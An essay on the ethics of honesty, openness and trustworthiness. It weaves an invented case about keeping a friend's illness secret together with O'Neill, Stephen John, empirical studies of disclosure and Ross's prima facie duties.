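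The head could withhold information if someone had applied for legal restrictions on disclosing it, or had asked a minister to turn the investigation into a statutory inquiry, which has formal powers. While an application for restrictions was pending, the inquiry would still receive as much of the information as it needed to decide the application. The duty also wouldn't require anyone to break an existing legal ban on disclosure. Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* adds that the bill expressly leaves the Official Secrets Act 1989 in force.

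This resembles Ana's choice to tell Cara only what she needs to know. The bill sends a secret to a small number of people who can judge whether the inquiry needs it, rather than leaving officers to choose between publishing it and keeping it hidden. The weak point is the head of the service, who may be embarrassed by what the officer has found. The bill guards against this by requiring officials not to favour their own position or anyone else's, but the inquiry may find it hard to tell if a head has left something out.

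## Telling people the truth when it may lower their trust

Under the Hillsborough Law, officials would have to volunteer information that might make the public trust them less. Ana can face the same problem even when she has no secret to keep for Ben. Suppose she does the accounts for Cara's project and finds that she entered a £400 bill twice. She has corrected the mistake and nobody has lost money. Cara may start checking Ana's work if she hears about the mistake, but if Ana says nothing, Cara will go on trusting her bookkeeping a little more than it deserves.

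Ana isn't lying if she keeps quiet, and she isn't misleading Cara either, unless she wants Cara to think that Ana never makes mistakes. But she has a reason to say nothing if she only wants Cara to trust her, and a reason to speak if she wants Cara to trust her as much as she deserves.

### Well-placed trust

O'Neill thinks we should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than aim for more trust. Suppose a town has ten garages, six of them honest and four that charge for repairs they haven't done. A driver who trusts all ten and picks one at random has a 40% chance of picking a cheat. A driver who trusts only five of the honest garages trusts less but never picks a cheat. If an advertising campaign persuaded everyone to trust all ten, trust in garages would rise and drivers would be worse off.

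In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be valuable to people who dupe others. She adds that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. Ana can keep good accounts and help Cara judge them, but she can't decide what Cara concludes.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argues that openness often fails to help people in Cara's position to judge. We trust relatives who don't tell us about their finances or love lives, and patients used to trust doctors partly because doctors kept things confidential. O'Neill thinks the main threat to trust is deception, not secrecy. Publishing more information reduces secrecy, but it doesn't stop people from publishing falsehoods, and it may encourage them to be evasive. An employer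 who knows a reference will become public may write something bland instead of saying what she thinks.

O'Neill also observes that trust seems to have fallen as openness has increased. This is weaker evidence. She points out in her own lectures that polls show what people tell pollsters, and that people who say they distrust water companies still drink tap water when they could buy bottled water. So we can't be sure that trust has fallen, let alone that openness made it fall. At most, we can say that a great deal of openness hasn't produced an obvious rise in trust.

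According to O'Neill, people need information that they can trace to a source and check. Ana could send Cara 600 pages of bank statements, which would be very open but wouldn't help much. Or she could write, "I entered the March printing bill twice. Here is the bill, and here is the corrected page." The note contains far less information, but Cara can check it in a minute. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* separates three things that people call transparency: merely disclosing information, making it publicly accessible, and allowing public criticism and sanctions. Someone can disclose information without doing much to help anyone hold them to account.

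Trust can be misplaced even without deception, since honest people like Eli at the railway station can be wrong. O'Neill is surely right that such mistakes are much less bad than deception. But Cara has reason to want to know about Ana's honest mistakes as well as any deception, because both affect how far she should rely on the accounts.

### John's case from climate science

O'Neill doubts that openness produces well-placed trust, but she still wants people to tell the truth. The philosopher Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent.

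He begins with how laypeople learn from experts. Hardly anyone can check a climate model, so most of us rely on institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. As Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, explains, John thinks that we then rely on two premises:

1. *The sociological premise.* Scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets scientific standards.
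2. *The epistemological premise.* If a claim meets scientific standards, I should accept it.

We can reject either premise while accepting the other. Astrologers' claims may well meet the standards of astrology, but most of us don't think that is a reason to believe them. Climate sceptics usually accept scientific standards but suspect that political or financial motives have led climate scientists to depart from them.

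John then argues that many laypeople have a false picture of how good science works. They may think, for example, that scientists should never be dogmatic, although a new theory sometimes needs stubborn defenders until someone can gather enough evidence for it. So they can mistake normal science for bad science when they see it up close.

John's main example is the 2009 release of climate scientists' emails hacked from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes several. In one, a scientist wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". In another, the same scientist said he and a colleague would keep two papers out of an IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!" These sound terrible, but Moore says closer inspection showed nothing like corruption or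 fraud.

This could happen to a reader who reasons correctly from a mistaken belief about how sound scientists write to each other. To use made-up numbers, suppose she believes that 900 of every 1,000 research groups are sound and 100 are corrupt, and that 90% of corrupt groups write embarrassing emails but only 10% of sound ones do. She would then expect such emails from 90 corrupt groups and 90 sound ones, so reading a group's embarrassing emails should lower her confidence in it from 90% to 50%. But if 90% of sound groups write them too, the emails are no evidence of corruption, and her confidence should stay at 90%.

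John calls this kind of trust fragile because it can be easily lost even when sound science warrants it. He accepts that openness might strengthen trust in the long term by teaching people what science is like. But in the short term, openness can help opponents of climate policy attack well-founded claims, and delaying that policy may be very harmful.

John argues against each of the supposed duties separately. His "honesty" means reporting one's uncertainties, which differs from the working sense, so it helps to ask whether the speaker in each of his cases is lying or misleading anyone:

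| Supposed duty | What it requires | A case against it | Lying or misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Saying publicly only what you believe | A spokesperson reports a panel's conclusion but privately disagrees | No, if she presents it as the panel's view |
| Openness or transparency | Showing people how you work | Leaked emails lead people to reject sound findings | No, if scientists merely keep their emails private |
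| Honesty, in John's sense | Reporting how uncertain you are | A precise forecast persuades people who would ignore a range | Yes, if the scientist knows that the precision is spurious |

Only the last case is a defense of dishonesty in the working sense. John compares the scientist to a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because the villagers wouldn't come for one. The villagers end up with a false belief about the number of wolves but a true and more important belief that the sheep are in danger. John says the shepherd has "well-led" rather than misled them.

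John still accepts that honesty should be the default, and he forbids "wishful speaking", passing off poorly established claims for some purpose other than giving people true beliefs. For example, the shepherd mustn't say there is a wolf just to get some company when he is only guessing.

### Why well-leading is risky

Under John's model, laypeople should trust scientific institutions if those institutions work well, but it is difficult to find out whether they do. O'Rourke (2018), in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, is doubtful about his own field, statistics. He warned a researcher that some third factor might explain the pattern in her data. She replied that a more senior statistician had assured her that a standard automated method was correct and that O'Rourke's worries just caused delay. She had already submitted the paper and expected a journal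 to accept it. She was deferring to an expert, much as John recommends, but nothing in the institution ensured that the expert's advice met a proper standard. O'Rourke thinks John's model suits settled findings better than ongoing research, where people need to understand some of the reasoning.

Well-leading also depends on the audience not knowing about it. Moore points out that experts can't admit to it without defeating it, and that it is unlikely to help where people already suspect them. In the email case, many people were suspicious from the start. An expert who hides doubts from a suspicious audience may lose more trust when the doubts come out than admitting them would have lost.

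Moore compares John's position to the way doctors used to treat patients. In a 1961 survey, 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and some thought treatment was futile. Moore concludes that experts' distrust of laypeople matters at least as much as laypeople's distrust of experts.

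These doctors may have kept their patients' trust, but the patients couldn't rely on them for the truth about cancer. Although the doctors meant to spare the ill, healthy patients who knew about the practice would also have had little reason to believe good news. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer, that tests are always accurate, and that doctors tell nine in ten patients with cancer that they're fine. Doctors will then reassure all 800 healthy patients and 180 of the ill ones. A patient who hears that she is fine still has an 18% chance of having cancer, compared with 20% before the test.

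A scientist who gives spuriously precise forecasts faces the same problem. If the public learns to expect false precision, it will stop believing precise forecasts, even those that deserve belief. If it doesn't, it may come to trust precision for its own sake. Trinity College Dublin's *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* describes how two Italian researchers claimed in 2025 to have used satellite radar to find a hidden city up to two kilometres beneath an Egyptian pyramid. People who trust science without understanding its technicalities may be impressed by credentials, fancy equipment and very exact numbers, whoever supplies them. The article also reports that people often take scientists' hesitation as weakness rather than honesty. This supports John's view of the public, but also suggests that his remedy would strengthen a habit that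 helps charlatans.

### Whether experts owe people openness

Figdor rejects John's explanation of why trust in science is fragile. She notes that people choose which of many competing institutions to believe, including universities, companies, newspapers and television channels. Someone may accept that the IPCC meets scientific standards and still listen to Fox News instead. John's model therefore needs a third premise, that people should favor scientific institutions and their standards over the alternatives. John compares science to a sausage factory. What people see inside the factory matters more when they can eat something else, because people who would otherwise starve will eat the sausages however disgusted they are.

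Figdor thinks openness can help an institution win people back, because it treats them with respect. She mentions *The New York Times*, which now explains how it verifies reports and why it sometimes doesn't name its sources. This shows that the newspaper's managers value openness, or think their readers do, but not that openness has made readers trust the paper more. Figdor grants that openness may not lead people to accept what they hear.

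Figdor's objection to the shepherd is stronger because it doesn't depend on what increases trust. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as mere means. But the shepherd also treats the villagers' beliefs as a means, since he wants them to come and save his sheep. Figdor argues that if it is wrong to manipulate people for one purpose, it is wrong to do it for the other. Even if the villagers care about the sheep too, the shepherd has decided for them how many wolves justify coming to help.

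Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view, but on the ground that expert authorities' positions of public trust give them strong obligations to be open, honest and transparent. We can put this in terms of commitments. Someone who accepts a post advising the public invites people to rely on her, and so takes on duties that a chemist who never leaves her laboratory may not have. Ana hasn't accepted any such post regarding Ben's health. So on Kelsall's argument, a public health agency can be obliged to publish its reasons even if Ana isn't obliged to tell Cara about Ben's illness. The argument does give Ana a reason to own up to the double entry, since Cara put her in charge of the accounts.

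Other philosophers of science accept that openness can reduce trust but deny that John has shown it reduces *warranted* trust. If I stop trusting a scientist only because I wrongly think that good scientists never argue, my distrust isn't justified. John could answer that people who ignore a flood warning are harmed whether or not their distrust was justified. But if experts hide their disagreements from me, I will keep thinking that good scientists never argue, and I will be just as shocked the next time a disagreement leaks. It seems better to publish the disagreements and explain why they are normal.

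These philosophers recommend that experts disclose the judgements that might matter to the audience's own choices. They don't think experts have to disclose every decision, because doing so would confuse people more than it helped. When a scientist calls a vaccine safe, for example, she has decided that its benefits are worth some risk of side effects. If she says so, people who weigh the risks differently can see which part of her advice rests on evidence and which on her values.

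John still has defenders, such as Lepoutre (2025), who argues in *Educational Falsehoods* that falsehoods can play an indispensable part in educating the public about urgent scientific matters when circumstances are far from ideal. One objection is that such falsehoods are deceptive, and so bad for autonomy, public trust and democratic accountability. Lepoutre concludes that this objection fails but helps to show when the falsehoods are permissible. This defence seems most plausible for simplifications that the audience could later learn about without feeling cheated. A schoolteacher who says that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets can tell the same pupils the truth two years later, but the shepherd would find it harder to explain the falsehood about the wolf.

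### Good news and bad news

Some people say that openness increases trust in science, and others say that it reduces it. Hyde, in *Lying increases trust in science* (2025), suggests that both are right, because openness about good news increases trust and openness about bad news reduces it. Institutions could therefore gain the most trust by always reporting good news, even if they had to make it up.

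In an article published by Bangor University, Hyde calls the "noble lie" a fake solution, because people have a right to know what their governments and scientists are doing and because lies usually come out. He thinks the underlying problem is that people expect scientists to be infallible and unbiased, and that the solution is to teach them that scientists can do good work without being either. The truth would then disappoint people less often.

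This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the solution it proposes is likely to be slow. It also doesn't apply to all bad news. If a scientist has taken money from a drug company, people may overreact because they assume that every such link is corrupt. But if he has invented his data, they ought to trust him less, so there is no paradox when openness lowers their trust. Likewise, Cara should hardly react to one duplicated bill if such a mistake is normal, but she should find another bookkeeper if Ana duplicates a bill every week.

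In *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones objects to treating openness as a way of gaining trust, and argues that institutions owe people an honest account of decisions that affect their lives, as a form of respect. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities discouraged people from wearing masks because the evidence for cloth masks was uncertain and hospitals needed the scarce medical ones. When the advice changed, officials often failed to distinguish these two reasons. People who had understood the first announcement as "masks don't work" could reasonably wonder which announcement was true.

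Williams-Jones thinks this failure to explain undermined trust more than the change itself did. That may well be true, but the argument from respect doesn't depend on it. If Cara is entitled to know about the duplicated bill, Ana should tell her even if Cara will trust her less as a result.

### What the experiments measured

Experimenters usually measure whether people trust someone, because that is easier than finding out whether the person deserves it. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer did this in *Prosocial Lies* (2015), which reports four studies of lies that benefit the person who hears them. They used a trust game, in which a participant can pass money to a partner, the money grows, and the partner decides whether to return a share. Participants passed money more readily to someone who had told a kind lie than to someone who had told a selfish truth.

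Levine and Schweitzer then separated the effects of the speaker's intentions from those of the deception and found that intentions mattered far more. They also distinguished trust in someone's goodwill from trust in their integrity, which they measured with a game in which participants either relied on a partner's message or checked it. Kind lies increased trust in goodwill but reduced trust in integrity. So if Ana tells Cara that a weak presentation was wonderful, Cara may be more willing to lend Ana money but less willing to rely on Ana's next review. These studies measured how much people trust kind liars, not whether kind liars are more likely to return the money.

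In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues report preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with ones that openly described its good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to have the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

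This is a problem for John's argument, which depends on candour lowering the public's trust, and for a simple version of Hyde's rule about bad news. But it supports John's worry that candour can make people less likely to act as experts would like. "Trust" in this debate can mean thinking well of the authorities or doing what they recommend, and a frank message can increase one while reducing the other. The experiments again measured trust rather than trustworthiness, since the authorities were just as competent whichever message people read.

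Ben faces a smaller version of this choice, because he could tell Cara about his illness himself. He may expect her to think less of him for having hidden it. *The psychology of secrets* (Young, 2024) describes research by Michael Kardas and colleagues in which participants predicted how someone would judge them for revealing a negative secret, and then revealed it. The secrets ranged from not being able to ride a bike to infidelity, and the listeners were strangers, friends or romantic partners. Listeners rated the participants as more honest and trustworthy than the participants had expected, even for the more serious secrets.

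These ratings are also about being trusted. They show that confessing does less harm than people fear, but they don't show that it is harmless. They fit the finding that people preferred a job applicant who admitted to an F over one who wouldn't answer. Another risk for Ben is that Cara might tell someone else, even if she thinks no worse of him. Young also reports that participants in Salerno and Slepian's research passed on more than a quarter of the secrets that people had confided directly to them.

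The only one of these experiments in which disclosure made anyone's conduct worse is Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a better view, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. Others earned more when the estimates were high, and the experimenters told some of the participants about this conflict of interest:

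| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, without disclosure | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, with disclosure | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates still rose by about $1. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected participants to discount what they said, or because they felt that a warning gave them permission.

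This experiment comes closest to measuring trustworthiness, because it records what the advisers did as well as what people thought of them. But the advisers didn't choose whether to disclose. The result shows what may happen when a rule requires disclosure but leaves the incentive in place. It doesn't show that people who volunteer their conflicts of interest give worse advice than people who hide them. If Ana recommends her cousin's printing firm to Cara, she should say that her cousin owns it and make sure she would have recommended it anyway. Better still, she could let someone else choose the printer.

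| Research | Being trusted | Being trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Schweitzer | Kind lies raised trust in goodwill and lowered trust in integrity | Not measured |
| Petersen and colleagues | Frankness about a vaccine's bad features raised trust in health authorities | Not measured |
| Kardas and colleagues | People who confessed received better ratings than they expected | Not measured |
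| Cain and colleagues | People still gave biased advice too much weight after a warning | Advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure |

### Experts who have to explain themselves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that openness can make experts worse at their jobs even if they have no conflict of interest. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), he builds on O'Neill's point that people who must explain themselves publicly may invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen thinks they may also start to act only on reasons the public will accept. Experts' reasons are often hard for anyone else to follow, so experts who do this can end up ignoring much of what they know.

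A nurse moves a child up the queue because something about him looks wrong. She has seen thousands of children and is usually right, but she can't say exactly what she noticed. If the hospital makes her choose a reason from a published list, she could tick "high temperature", which would be dishonest. Or she could wait until the child's temperature really is high, which would be honest and open but would make her less competent and, on the working definition, less trustworthy.

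Nguyen makes a similar argument about communities. People who share a history may understand each other's reasons without being able to explain them to outsiders. If they have to justify every decision publicly, they may stop relying on the understanding that made their decisions good.

O'Neill describes a related effect of performance targets. If officials judge hospitals by the length of their waiting lists, a hospital can improve its figures by doing whichever operations shorten the list fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. Its managers are then being open about a number that is no longer a good measure of how well the hospital treats patients.

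Nguyen accepts that openness also exposes corruption, so his argument isn't a general defence of secrecy. The doctors in the 1961 survey would presumably have said they were using expert judgement too. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a nurse who can't explain a good decision from a doctor who doesn't want to explain a bad one.

One solution is to judge experts by their results. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argues that fund managers do worse when clients make them explain their strategies than when clients look only at their returns. Moore points out that judging by results won't work for climate scientists, because we can't wait a century to see whether their forecasts were right. It would work for the nurse if the hospital checked how many of the children she moved up the queue turned out to be seriously ill.

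Where results come too late, Moore suggests relying on "trust proxies", intermediaries who know enough to tell good practice from bad and whose interests are closer to ours. AIDS activists served as proxies for many patients when they learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. After the climate emails came out, a parliamentary committee and others investigated, so people who couldn't interpret the emails themselves could rely on someone who had studied them. Moore adds that distrust can be useful here, because it leads people to demand the scrutiny and safeguards that make experts behave better.

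Intermediaries can be biased or incompetent too, so people still have to judge whom to trust. But it may be easier to find one good intermediary than to learn climate science. Cara doesn't know enough about bookkeeping to tell whether one duplicated bill is a bad sign. She could ask an accountant friend to look through Ana's records for an hour, but he can't help much unless Ana lets him see the original mistake as well as the corrected page.

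## Choosing when the three still conflict

When Ana admits to the duplicated bill, she is honest, open and trustworthy, even if Cara trusts her less afterwards. She seems unable to be all three when Cara asks about Ben and refusing to answer would give him away. Some philosophers would reply that genuine virtues never conflict, so Ana has misunderstood what virtues are.

### The unity of the virtues

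Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* treats each virtue as a mean between excess and deficiency, determined by the right rule. *Moral Character* (Badhwar, 2013) quotes his description of a virtuous person as feeling and acting "at the right times and on the right occasions and towards the right ...". On this view, nobody can be too honest or too brave. Someone who runs across a motorway for a bet is reckless, not very brave, and someone who tells everybody about Ben's illness is indiscreet, not very open. If openness includes judgement about when and to whom to speak, Ana is as open as she should be when she tells Cara nothing.

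Openness in the working sense doesn't include this judgement, since a person can be ready to share things without knowing when to stop. It is closer to what Aristotle calls natural virtue than to what he calls virtue in the strict sense. Even Miller's account of honesty has an Aristotelian element, since Byerly reports that Miller thinks an honest person needs practical wisdom, partly to work out what counts as honesty in a particular situation.

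Practical wisdom is also what ties the virtues together for Aristotle. As Badhwar explains, he thinks that nobody has a full virtue without it, that it concerns a person's good as a whole, and that nobody has it without the virtues of character. So anyone who has one virtue has them all. Bailey (2010), in *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?*, sets out a version of the argument by the philosopher John McDowell:

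1. A virtue leads only to right conduct.
2. Concerns belonging to any of the virtues can arise in the same situation.
3. Someone who is insensitive to one of these concerns will sometimes act wrongly when it arises.
4. So nobody fully has one virtue without having the others.

Suppose Ana is very good at keeping secrets but gives no thought to anyone's safety. If Ben had blackouts, she would keep them secret and let Cara get into his car. On McDowell's argument, Ana's discretion isn't a full virtue even if Ben never has a blackout, because what she would do counts as well as what she does.

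### Doubts about unity

The conclusion seems to fit real people badly. Bailey points out that Gandhi was apparently too controlling of his sons, but it would be odd to deny his fortitude for that reason. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse says we are surprised when someone generous or courageous turns out to have done something repugnant, which suggests that we expect virtues to come together. Daniel Jacobson finds this surprise odd. The blog post *What's up with the unity of the virtues?* (2021) also expresses puzzlement at it, because hypocrisy and moral complexity are common.

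Badhwar limits the unity of the virtues to particular areas of life. A courageous judge may be an unkind mother, but to be a virtuous judge she needs justice and whatever other virtues judging calls for. Badhwar thinks no finite person could understand enough to be virtuous in every area. Her version is easier to believe, but it doesn't help Ana much, because Ben and Cara are both her friends, so their claims fall in the same area of her life.

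Wolf (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*, also offers a qualified defence. She argues that virtue involves knowing what matters, and that this knowledge is holistic, so fully having one virtue requires the knowledge needed for all the others. This is plausible in Ana's case, because she can't know how much Ben's privacy matters compared with other things unless she also knows how much Cara's plans matter. But even with that knowledge, she could be unable to protect both Ben's privacy and Cara's plans.

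Bailey suggests that some virtues are "close" to each other because they take similar attention and practice, as kindness and compassion do, while others are further apart. This may explain why it is so tempting to think that one virtue contains another. People may tend to acquire honesty and openness together because both take practice in saying uncomfortable things, whereas discretion takes practice in not saying them.

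Lott's *Does Human Nature Conflict with Itself?* quotes Philippa Foot's distinction between two ways in which virtues might conflict. First, the claims of justice and charity can conflict in a particular case. Foot thinks this is easy to accommodate, because someone who refuses to violate one person's rights to help another is no less charitable for refusing. The second kind of conflict, in which a man "can only become good in one way by being bad in another", is much harder to accept.

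Ana's refusal to tell Cara about Ben is the easier kind of conflict, because respecting Ben's rights doesn't make her a less open person. The harder kind would arise if years of guarding other people's secrets had left her unable to talk freely even about her own feelings. Foot said the subject was ready to be explored but didn't explore it.

Lott replies that such losses come from bad circumstances rather than from the virtues themselves. He imagines a talented young writer in a poor village who must choose between studying and caring for his sick family. The writer can't develop both his mind and his loyalty, but only because he is unlucky, whereas no amount of luck would let someone be both just and unjust. Ana's guardedness would also come from her circumstances, since keeping Ben's secrets doesn't require her to hide her own feelings, though an undercover agent might have to do both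 for years. Lott accepts that most people may face such circumstances, but he denies that this shows human virtues are incompatible as such.

A. D. M. Walker thinks that someone can be kind without being just, or just without being kind. But according to *The Compatibility of Justice and Kindness* (2009), he also holds that a trait is no longer a virtue if it leads someone to violate the minimal requirements of another virtue. On this view, Ana's openness would stop being a virtue if it led her to announce Ben's illness. If she and Greg both met those minimal requirements, she could be rather more open and less discreet than he is without either of them lacking a virtue.

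Frankness and tact seem to conflict more directly. Suppose Cara asks what Ana thought of her presentation, which was dull. If Ana says so, she seems franker but less tactful than someone who praises the slides. If people have a virtue to the extent that they exercise it, nobody can have the highest degree of both. Michael Slote similarly claims that frankness and tact conflict although we need both. Bryan (2013) replies in *A Feminist Defense of the Unity of the Virtues* that Slote hasn't asked whether the conflict comes from misunderstanding what each virtue demands. For example, frankness may require Ana to tell Cara that the talk dragged, but not require her to say it in front of Cara's boss. Understanding the virtues this way removes many conflicts but not all, since Cara may be hurt however gently Ana puts it.

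### From virtues to reasons

Suppose that refusing to answer would reveal Ben's illness. An Aristotelian may say that a wise Ana will still find an act that goes against neither honesty nor trustworthiness. If that act is refusing, then true trustworthiness doesn't always require her to protect the secret, and if it is lying, then true honesty doesn't forbid every lie. But this doesn't help Ana decide, because she can tell which act is consistent with both virtues only after she has worked out whether Cara's claim not to be deceived matters more than Ben's claim to secrecy.

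The Aristotelian view restates the conflict as one between reasons. Lott sees a similar weakness in the reply that each virtue limits what the others require. People who think virtues conflict will say that this reply assumes the harmony they dispute.

The restatement does change how Ana thinks of herself. If she believes that every refusal makes her a slightly less open person, she may tell people things just to keep up her self-image. The Aristotelian view removes that temptation. But on that view a justified lie isn't dishonest, so Cara can't complain that Ana was dishonest with her, only that Ana's reasons weren't good enough. On the working definitions, Ana's lie is dishonest even if she was right to tell it.

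### Three kinds of demand

The three virtues also make demands of different kinds, and this determines which conflicts are hard to avoid:

| | Honesty | Openness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of Ana | Not to lie or mislead | To be ready to share, with latitude about what and with whom | To meet her commitments |
| Who can complain if she fails | Whoever she deceives | Usually nobody in particular | The person she made the commitment to |
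| Can she comply by saying nothing? | Usually | Not in general, but she can share something else or wait | It depends on what she undertook |
| Can its demands clash with each other? | Rarely | Yes, but she can choose among them | Yes |

Honesty consists mostly of prohibitions, and people can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. The exceptions are cases like Dave's, where silence would mislead the class.

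Openness leaves far more room for choice, because a general readiness to share never obliges someone to share a particular fact with a particular person at a particular time. Philosophers who follow Kant call duties with this kind of latitude "imperfect", in the sense of incomplete. Ana can decline to tell Cara about Ben and still be open with her about her own week or what she thinks of the budget.

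Commitments are much less flexible. Ben can release Ana from her promise to him, but Cara can't, and Ana can't make up for breaking it by being kind to someone else. Two promises can also conflict, as Singer observed, and the risk grows quickly as Ana makes more of them. Five promises form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 10% with five promises and 85% with 20.

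Openness is so flexible that most apparent conflicts between it and trustworthiness disappear, because Ana can be open about something else. Three kinds of conflict are harder to avoid.

One conflict arises when refusing to answer would reveal the secret. Ana can't lie to Cara without being dishonest, but her commitment to Ben may require her to keep Cara from finding out. If she promised Ben only that she wouldn't tell anyone, she can keep her word by refusing to answer, though this may not reassure him.

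Another case arises when Ana owes someone a disclosure that would break a confidence. Her obligation to disclose must come from something other than openness, such as the danger that Ben's blackouts pose to Cara or the duties of a job, so the conflict is not between openness and trustworthiness. A therapist who learns of a threat like the one in *Tarasoff* has to act because someone may die, however private he is himself.

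Ana can also make incompatible promises. Suppose she promised Cara months ago to warn her if anyone was likely to leave the project. Ben then makes Ana promise to keep his illness to herself, and adds that he will probably have to leave. Ana must either break her promise to Ben by warning Cara or break her promise to Cara by staying silent. She can do either honestly, and openness gives her no reason to treat her promise to Cara as more binding than her promise to Ben.

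### Three ways to choose

We can use the earlier figures to compare ways of choosing. Silence is safe if Ana always refuses such questions, because a refusal then leaves Cara's suspicion at 10%. Silence is revealing if Ana usually answers, because a refusal then raises Cara's suspicion to 69%. A lie that Cara fully believes lowers her suspicion to zero, so it protects the secret by 10 percentage points more than refusing in the first case and by 69 points more in the second.

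It also matters what would happen if the secret got out. In the ordinary version, Ben would be embarrassed and might lose his part in the project. In the grave version, people in their town have attacked others with the same illness, and Cara tells her brother everything.

**A fixed order with honesty first.** Ana can rank honesty above her commitments and her commitments above openness. She rules out every dishonest act, then chooses the remaining act that best meets her commitments, using openness only to break ties. She refuses to answer whether silence is safe or revealing, though if it is revealing, Cara will probably work out the truth.

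The most serious objection to this order is that it ignores how much is at stake. In the grave version, Ana would let Ben's attackers learn about his illness rather than tell Cara one small lie. Someone who puts honesty first can reply that Ana should have made a habit of refusing, and warned Ben that she wouldn't lie for him. This reply is good if she did warn him, but much weaker if Ben had no chance to choose, as when a murderer asks where he is hiding.

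Ross calls duties such as keeping promises *prima facie* duties. Each one counts for or against an act, and would settle what to do if nothing else were relevant. The others include not lying, making up for wrongs, returning favours, helping people and not harming them. When these duties conflict, Ross thinks we should do whatever the weightier ones support in the circumstances. He gives no complete ranking, but he thinks promises usually carry a great deal of weight.

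When silence is safe, Ana should refuse, since a lie would do little more for Ben and would wrong Cara. When silence is revealing and the secret is ordinary, a lie would help Ben a good deal but would still wrong Cara, so Ana should probably still refuse. In the grave version, she should probably lie. The percentages are of limited help to her because they measure how likely Cara is to guess, not how bad it would be if she did.

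Weighing gives Ana a lot of freedom to reach the answer she wants. If she hates awkward silences and lies easily, she may overrate the importance of Ben's privacy. Ross's defenders can reply that a fixed order needs judgement too, for instance about whether an ambiguous remark is misleading, and that reasons can be good or bad even without a scale to measure them. Ana should also be able to reduce her bias by asking whether she would decide the same way if Cara were a closer friend, or if she found lying harder. But two careful people may still weigh the same reasons differently, so Cara can't easily predict when Ana would lie to her. Honesty first has the advantage of making this easier to predict.

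**An order that permits lies for grave confidences.** Ana can rank grave confidences first, then honesty, her other commitments and openness. She then lies only when the secret is grave and silence would reveal it. If silence would keep a grave secret, she refuses to answer, because she doesn't need to lie. She also refuses when the secret is ordinary, even if silence would reveal it.

But other people often have the most reason to know the gravest secrets. If Ben could lose his job over his blackouts, they are a grave matter for him, but Cara could be killed if Ana tells her he is fit to drive. The order therefore needs another condition, that the lie must not expose anyone else to comparable harm. Ana may then lie to protect Ben from attackers but not to keep him driving. This brings back some of Ross's weighing, because Ana has to compare harms, but she does so only for grave secrets,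 and she can tell Cara in advance what sort of lie she would tell and why.

| Way of choosing | Silence safe | Silence revealing, ordinary secret | Silence revealing, grave secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty first | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ross's weighing | Refuse | Probably refuse | Probably lie |
| Lies permitted for grave confidences | Refuse | Refuse | Lie |

The choice of method matters much less often than you would expect from the arguments about it, because Ana needs to choose mainly when a secret is grave and she can't keep it by refusing to answer.

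The two fixed orders give Ana little help with her incompatible promises. Putting honesty first stops her from pretending to Cara that she has no news, but leaves open which promise to break. The order for grave confidences favours Ben if his secret is grave, but otherwise leaves the same question open. Under Ross's approach, Ana can still compare what each person would lose. Before doing that, she should ask Ben to release her from her promise. If he won't, she might advise Cara to arrange a stand-in for everyone on the project, including Ana herself. That would give Cara most of the benefit of the promised warning without singling Ben out.

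### What Ana owes the person she lets down

If Ana refuses and Cara guesses, Ana has let Ben down. She should tell him soon, because he may want to speak to Cara before Cara speaks to anyone else. She should also explain why she didn't lie, so that he knows what to expect next time.

If Ana lies to Cara, explaining afterwards is harder. "I lied to you about Ben's health" gives away the secret that the lie protected. Even "I told you something untrue last week and can't say what" may start Cara guessing. So Ana may have to wait until Ben recovers or agrees that she can tell Cara. Until then, she can at least avoid adding to the lie. If Cara says she's glad Ben is well, Ana needn't invent details, such as a tennis match, to support it.

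An apology for a justified lie can itself be dishonest, as it would be if Ana said "I should never have done it" while believing that she was right. But she can apologize for what the lie did to Cara without calling it a mistake: "I lied to you, and you had every reason to expect the truth. I'm sorry. I thought Ben was in danger, and I still think I had to." Cara may not like this apology, but it is honest, and it lets her decide how far to believe Ana in future.

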